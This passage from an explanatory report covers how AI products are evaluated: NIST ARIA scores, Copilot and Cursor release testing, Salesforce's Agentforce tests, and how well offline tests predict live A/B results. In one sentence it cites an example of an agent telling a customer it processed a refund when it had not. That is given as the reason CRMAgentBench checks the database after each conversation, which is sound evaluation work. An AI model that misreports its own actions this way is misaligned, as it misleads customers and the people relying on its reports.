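| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application doing a different task. Each column's overall score is the highest of its three level scores, and a different level was highest in each column. Leaving out any one level would therefore have made one of the applications look safer.

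The scores do not show that people's behaviour caused these differences, because the levels also used different prompts. The meal planner's high score in model testing is based on eight requests, at least one of which practically invited unsafe advice. NIST plans to add measures of uncertainty, which the example scores lack.

ARIA's field testing is not a workflow study either. Testers did tasks set by NIST, such as planning a trip, and no comparison group did the same tasks without AI. The questionnaires can show that users found a travel planner unreliable, but not whether it saved them time. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that the programme does not certify products.

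### How two coding companies choose what to release

The most detailed public account of a full sequence is about GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, which suggests code as a programmer types. Until recently, Copilot used three models: one to complete the current line, one to edit nearby lines and one to edit distant ones. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft CodeAI and VS Code teams, 2026) describes replacing them with a single model in two steps, first merging the two editing models and then adding completion.

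The developers saved a version of the model every 100 training steps and tested each on 19 cases that it had to handle well. They added these cases late in the first step, so they did not test earlier versions on them. The promising versions went through four larger sets of tests, and Microsoft's staff then used the best of these in their own work. The developers then ran A/B tests of the remaining versions on a small random share of users, usually for at least a week. In all, 223 training runs led to 24 candidates for A/B tests, and Microsoft released two.

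The A/B tests tracked 12 measures, including how many suggestions programmers accepted or dismissed and how much accepted code remained after five minutes. The developers used several because any single measure can mislead. A model that makes more suggestions may get more of them accepted, but it also interrupts people more often. Microsoft released a candidate only if it achieved its intended improvement without a statistically significant loss on the other important measures. It also held candidates back if the results were too uncertain or if staff noticed serious faults.

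Cursor has its own benchmark, CursorBench, which Epoch AI describes as a set of ambiguous tasks from real sessions in Cursor's editor. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cursor built it because scores on public benchmarks no longer matched developers' reactions to new models. One task consists of a pasted error report and the word "fix".

The choice of benchmark can change how large an improvement looks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for three generations of Cursor's own model:

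| | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 |

The second upgrade raised the public benchmark score slightly less than the first did (7.8 points against 9.0), but it raised the CursorBench score nearly three times as much (17.1 against 6.2). CursorBench may be closer to what Cursor's customers do, but Cursor sells Composer and trained it for this kind of work, so a large gain on its own test needs support from live results.

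Cursor runs live A/B tests of different versions of its agent. Heule and Katz describe two measures of quality. The first, "Keep Rate", is the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's project after a set time. The second is a language model's judgment of whether users were satisfied, based on their replies. Someone who moves on to the next feature is probably happier than someone who pastes in an error message. Both measures are more informative than a click on "accept", but neither measures time saved, and users may keep poor code because they haven't noticed its flaws.

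Cursor's offline and live results agreed in one case. In November 2025, Cursor reported that letting its agent search code by meaning raised accuracy by 12.5% in offline tests, and that users kept more of the code and made fewer dissatisfied requests. Two months earlier, it had announced a model for inline suggestions that made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions was therefore almost unchanged (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The benefit was fewer interruptions, which a reader who saw only the 28% figure could easily miss.

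Cursor also keeps changing its benchmark. Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% on CursorBench, but the newer Fable 5.2 scores only 61.3% on the current version, 4.1, probably because version 4.0 added longer and harder tasks. The current table also lists the average cost per task, which is $48.11 for Fable 5.2 at its highest setting and $10.67 for the leader, a version of Gemini 4 that scores 65.4%.

### Salesforce's support assistant

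Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, answers questions on its help site with its own AI product, Agentforce. Zachary Stauber, a director there, says his team at first read every conversation, which became impossible when there were thousands a week. The team now tests Agentforce with invented questions based on support records and web searches. Experts write what a good answer to each question must contain, and an AI judge passes an answer only if it is relevant, correct and complete.

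The team runs the whole set twice a month, and an update has to match or beat the usual score before release. The team also writes questions for new features and then adds them to the permanent set. When Salesforce added the assistant to the help site for Slack, its messaging product, it wrote 96 questions.

The pass rate rose from 60% in October 2025 to 76%. The first test had around a hundred questions and later testing used several hundred, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but the newer questions may have been easier. The team also found "false failures", good answers that failed because of faults in the criteria or the marking. Correcting these faults would raise the score without improving the assistant.

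Stauber says the pass rate is not enough on its own, so Salesforce also looks at how many customers get their problem solved and how many ask for a human. He gives no figures for either and describes no randomized comparison. His account is therefore evidence that the answers improved by Salesforce's standards, but not that customers benefited. The test also covers only the first answer in a conversation.

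An agent's answer can also seem good but be untrue. Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that tells a customer it has processed a refund when it has not. CRMAgentBench, another Salesforce benchmark, therefore checks the customer database after the conversation. The agent passes only if it has made the right changes and no others, without using forbidden tools.

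The benchmark can also repeat each task to measure reliability. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). When the best models neared perfect scores, Salesforce added harder tasks. The best model scored 66% on these, compared with 96% on the easy ones. Checking the database makes the test much more realistic, but it is still an intrinsic evaluation. Salesforce sells such agents, so it has a commercial interest in both accounts.

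### Checking a test against live results

An organisation can use its past releases to check whether its own test predicts live results. Suppose a company has released six versions of a support assistant. For each version, it knows the change in the score on its own test and, from an A/B test, the change in the share of customers whose problem was solved.

| Release | Change in test score | Live change | Rank on test | Rank live |
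|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8 points | +1.1 points | 1 | 2 |
| B | +6 | −0.4 | 2 | 6 |
| C | +5 | +1.4 | 3 | 1 |
| D | +3 | +0.6 | 4 | 3 |
| E | +2 | +0.2 | 5 | 4 |
| F | −1 | −0.3 | 6 | 5 |

The test and the live result went in the same direction for five of the six releases, but someone who predicted that every release would help would have been right about four.

The rank correlation uses the difference d between a release's two ranks, where n is the number of releases:

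ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 24) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.31

About 28% of random orderings would give a correlation at least this high. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.9, so the test could be anything from badly misleading to excellent. Removing release B alone would raise the correlation to 0.90.

B's live result may itself be wrong. If each live change has a standard error of 0.5 points, B's true effect could be anywhere from −1.4 to +0.6. The company should read some of B's conversations to look for a cause, but it shouldn't abandon its test because of one release. Even if the true correlation were 0.5, the company would need about 29 releases to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

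Microsoft had more data but still could not establish whether its offline tests predicted A/B results. It had 20 completed A/B tests to compare them with, and most comparisons in each step of the project used 8 to 10. None of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On one test set, candidates with higher scores tended to have more suggestions accepted but also more dismissed, perhaps because the test favoured models that made more suggestions. The most promising test used an AI judge that was told whether programmers had accepted or rejected an earlier suggestion in the same situation. Candidates that scored higher on it had fewer dismissals in both steps (correlations of −0.71 and −0.45).

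Noise can also make a good test look poor. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives a formula for this:

observed R² = true R² × reliability of the test × reliability of the live results

Here R² is the share of the variation in live effects that changes in the test score explain, and reliability is the share of a measurement's variation that is real rather than noise. In the paper's example, the true R² is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, so the company would observe an R² of only 0.24. It can correct for this if it knows how noisy its measurements are.

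Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, proposes using the corrected relationship to sort new changes into three groups. The company would release a change without an A/B test if the chance that it does no good is low enough, drop it if the chance that it helps is low enough, and test everything else. With a 5% limit on both risks, the numbers in his example imply that the company could release changes that raise the score by at least 3.8 points and drop those that lower it by at least 3.9. Only about 10% of changes would be released or dropped this way, so even a test that explains 60% of the variation in live effects would replace few A/B tests. On real data from 183 A/B tests in the Upworthy Research Archive, the relationship was so weak that the rule sent every change to an A/B test.

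A company that releases some changes based on test scores alone no longer learns whether those scores predict A/B test results for such changes. Schultzberg therefore recommends running A/B tests on a random selection of them.

Some companies report a stronger relationship between offline evaluations and live results. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a system that proposes product changes and an AI judge that grades them. The judge's correctness grades had a correlation of 0.74 with live test results. In *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (2026), improvements in an offline relevance score were associated with more clicks and purchases, although the link was weaker for models trained on user behaviour. A test's predictive value therefore depends on the product and the kind of change, so a company can't assume that another company's result applies to its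 own product.

### Changing the test to match outcomes

If a benchmark ranks models differently from how users rank them, one remedy is to give some questions more weight. Suppose that model A answers questions 1 and 2 correctly and model B answers only question 3 correctly. A wins by two points to one. If users prefer B, weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 reverse the result, giving B 1.5 points and A 1. Such weights are easy to find for two models, but it is harder to find weights that also rank new models as users would.

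Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tried this with results for 4,576 models on six benchmarks. They kept one benchmark aside to create the target ranking, which left 21,065 questions. A model's score is the weighted sum of its results, and the program chooses the weights that minimise the total of this penalty over all pairs in which model i should rank above model j:

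penalty = log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the two models' scores. The penalty is close to zero if the preferred model is well ahead and grows if it is behind.

The researchers learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on models with at least 70 billion parameters. The table shows how often each method put two of these large models in the right order. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The four targets come from reward models, programs trained to predict which answers people will prefer.

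| Target | Equal weights | Best single task | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 54.2% | 67.5% | 77.8% |
| Helpfulness (GPT2) | 48.0% | 62.1% | 62.0% |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 55.9% | 69.4% | 77.4% |
| Honesty (DPA) | 56.7% | 67.9% | 74.6% |

Reweighting clearly helped in three of the four cases. In the fourth, using only the task that best matched the target worked just as well. But the experiment does not show that reweighting can predict usefulness, because no person used the models. The method matched the rankings of other programs, and a real outcome such as time saved could be much harder to match.

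The method also needs far more data than a company would have. Gutierrez and colleagues got good results with about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, whereas Microsoft had live results for 20 candidates. In principle, 20 well-chosen models could be enough, but the researchers chose theirs using information that nobody would have in advance. A question can also get a high weight just because stronger models tend to do better at everything.

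Turning live failures into new test questions takes much less data. Microsoft's 19 cases began this way. Staff noticed that the model sometimes wrote the right code a line or two away from where it belonged. Neither the offline tests nor the A/B tests had revealed this fault. The developers added such failures to the must-pass cases and trained later versions on examples of the correct behaviour.

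The test may end up covering only known faults. Both models that Microsoft released had the best score of their training run on the 19 cases, but in the second step these scores had almost no correlation with live results. The scores can show that an old fault has come back but, as the Microsoft developers acknowledge, are a poor measure of overall quality.

A test made only of failures is also unfair to the model that produced them. Suppose the current model and a rival each fail 100 of 1,000 live cases, and their failures are unrelated. On a test built from the current model's 100 failures, the current model scores 0%. The rival fails about ten of them and scores about 90%, although the two models are equally good. A fair comparison needs a random sample of live cases as well.

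### When the results disagreed

In these four cases, a company's other evidence and its live results pointed in different directions:

| Change | Test or staff judgement | Live result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot: one model for everything | More accurate on all three code-completion tests | 12% more dismissals, 12% to 13% less accepted code kept | Released only with changes to the editor |
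| Copilot: early merged models | Staff found misplaced code | The tracked measures did not reveal it | Held back and retrained |
| Copilot: final model | Failed one of the 19 must-pass cases | No significant loss on the main measures | Released |
| Cursor: costlier model for summarising long sessions | Seemed promising | Negligible difference in quality | Shelved |

The first case is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the two tests used different baselines. Offline, the developers compared the new model with the merged editing model alone. In the A/B test, the control group also had the specialised completion model, which was a much stronger baseline. An offline test should compare the same systems that users will have.

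The changes to the editor mattered at least as much as the model. One change kept ignored suggestions from reappearing in another form, which cut dismissals by 22% with the same model. With all four changes, the new system had 10% fewer dismissals than the old one and showed suggestions 11% sooner. A benchmark that tests only the model could not have measured the benefit of these changes.

The evidence for the 10% estimate is weak, since the estimate is not significant after correction for the 12 measures. It may also be too high, because Microsoft picked the winner from many candidates using the same A/B tests that supplied the estimate. The amount of accepted code that programmers kept after 30 seconds fell by 3%. This fall was not significant, but the confidence interval runs from a 9% loss to a 2% gain, so there may still have been a real loss. The developers also surveyed about 200 of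 the most active users within Microsoft. Of the 25 who replied, 22 noticed no difference in quality and three thought it had improved.

Live results can also mislead, because people change what they ask for when they get a better model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that a benchmark and an A/B test can rank two models differently for this reason. The paper gives a condition that guarantees the two rankings agree, but checking it requires information about how each model changes users' requests.

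Suppose that an old model solves 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones, while a new model solves 92% and 60%. Users of the old model mostly ask easy questions, but users of the new one soon learn to bring it harder problems:

| | Easy requests | Hard requests | Solved per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 | 20 | 72 easy + 10 hard = 82 |
| New model | 50 | 50 | 46 easy + 30 hard = 76 |

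The new model is better at both kinds of request, yet its success rate in the A/B test is six points lower. A company that chose by success rate would reject it, but it is the better choice if solving a hard problem is worth more than 1.3 times as much as solving an easy one.
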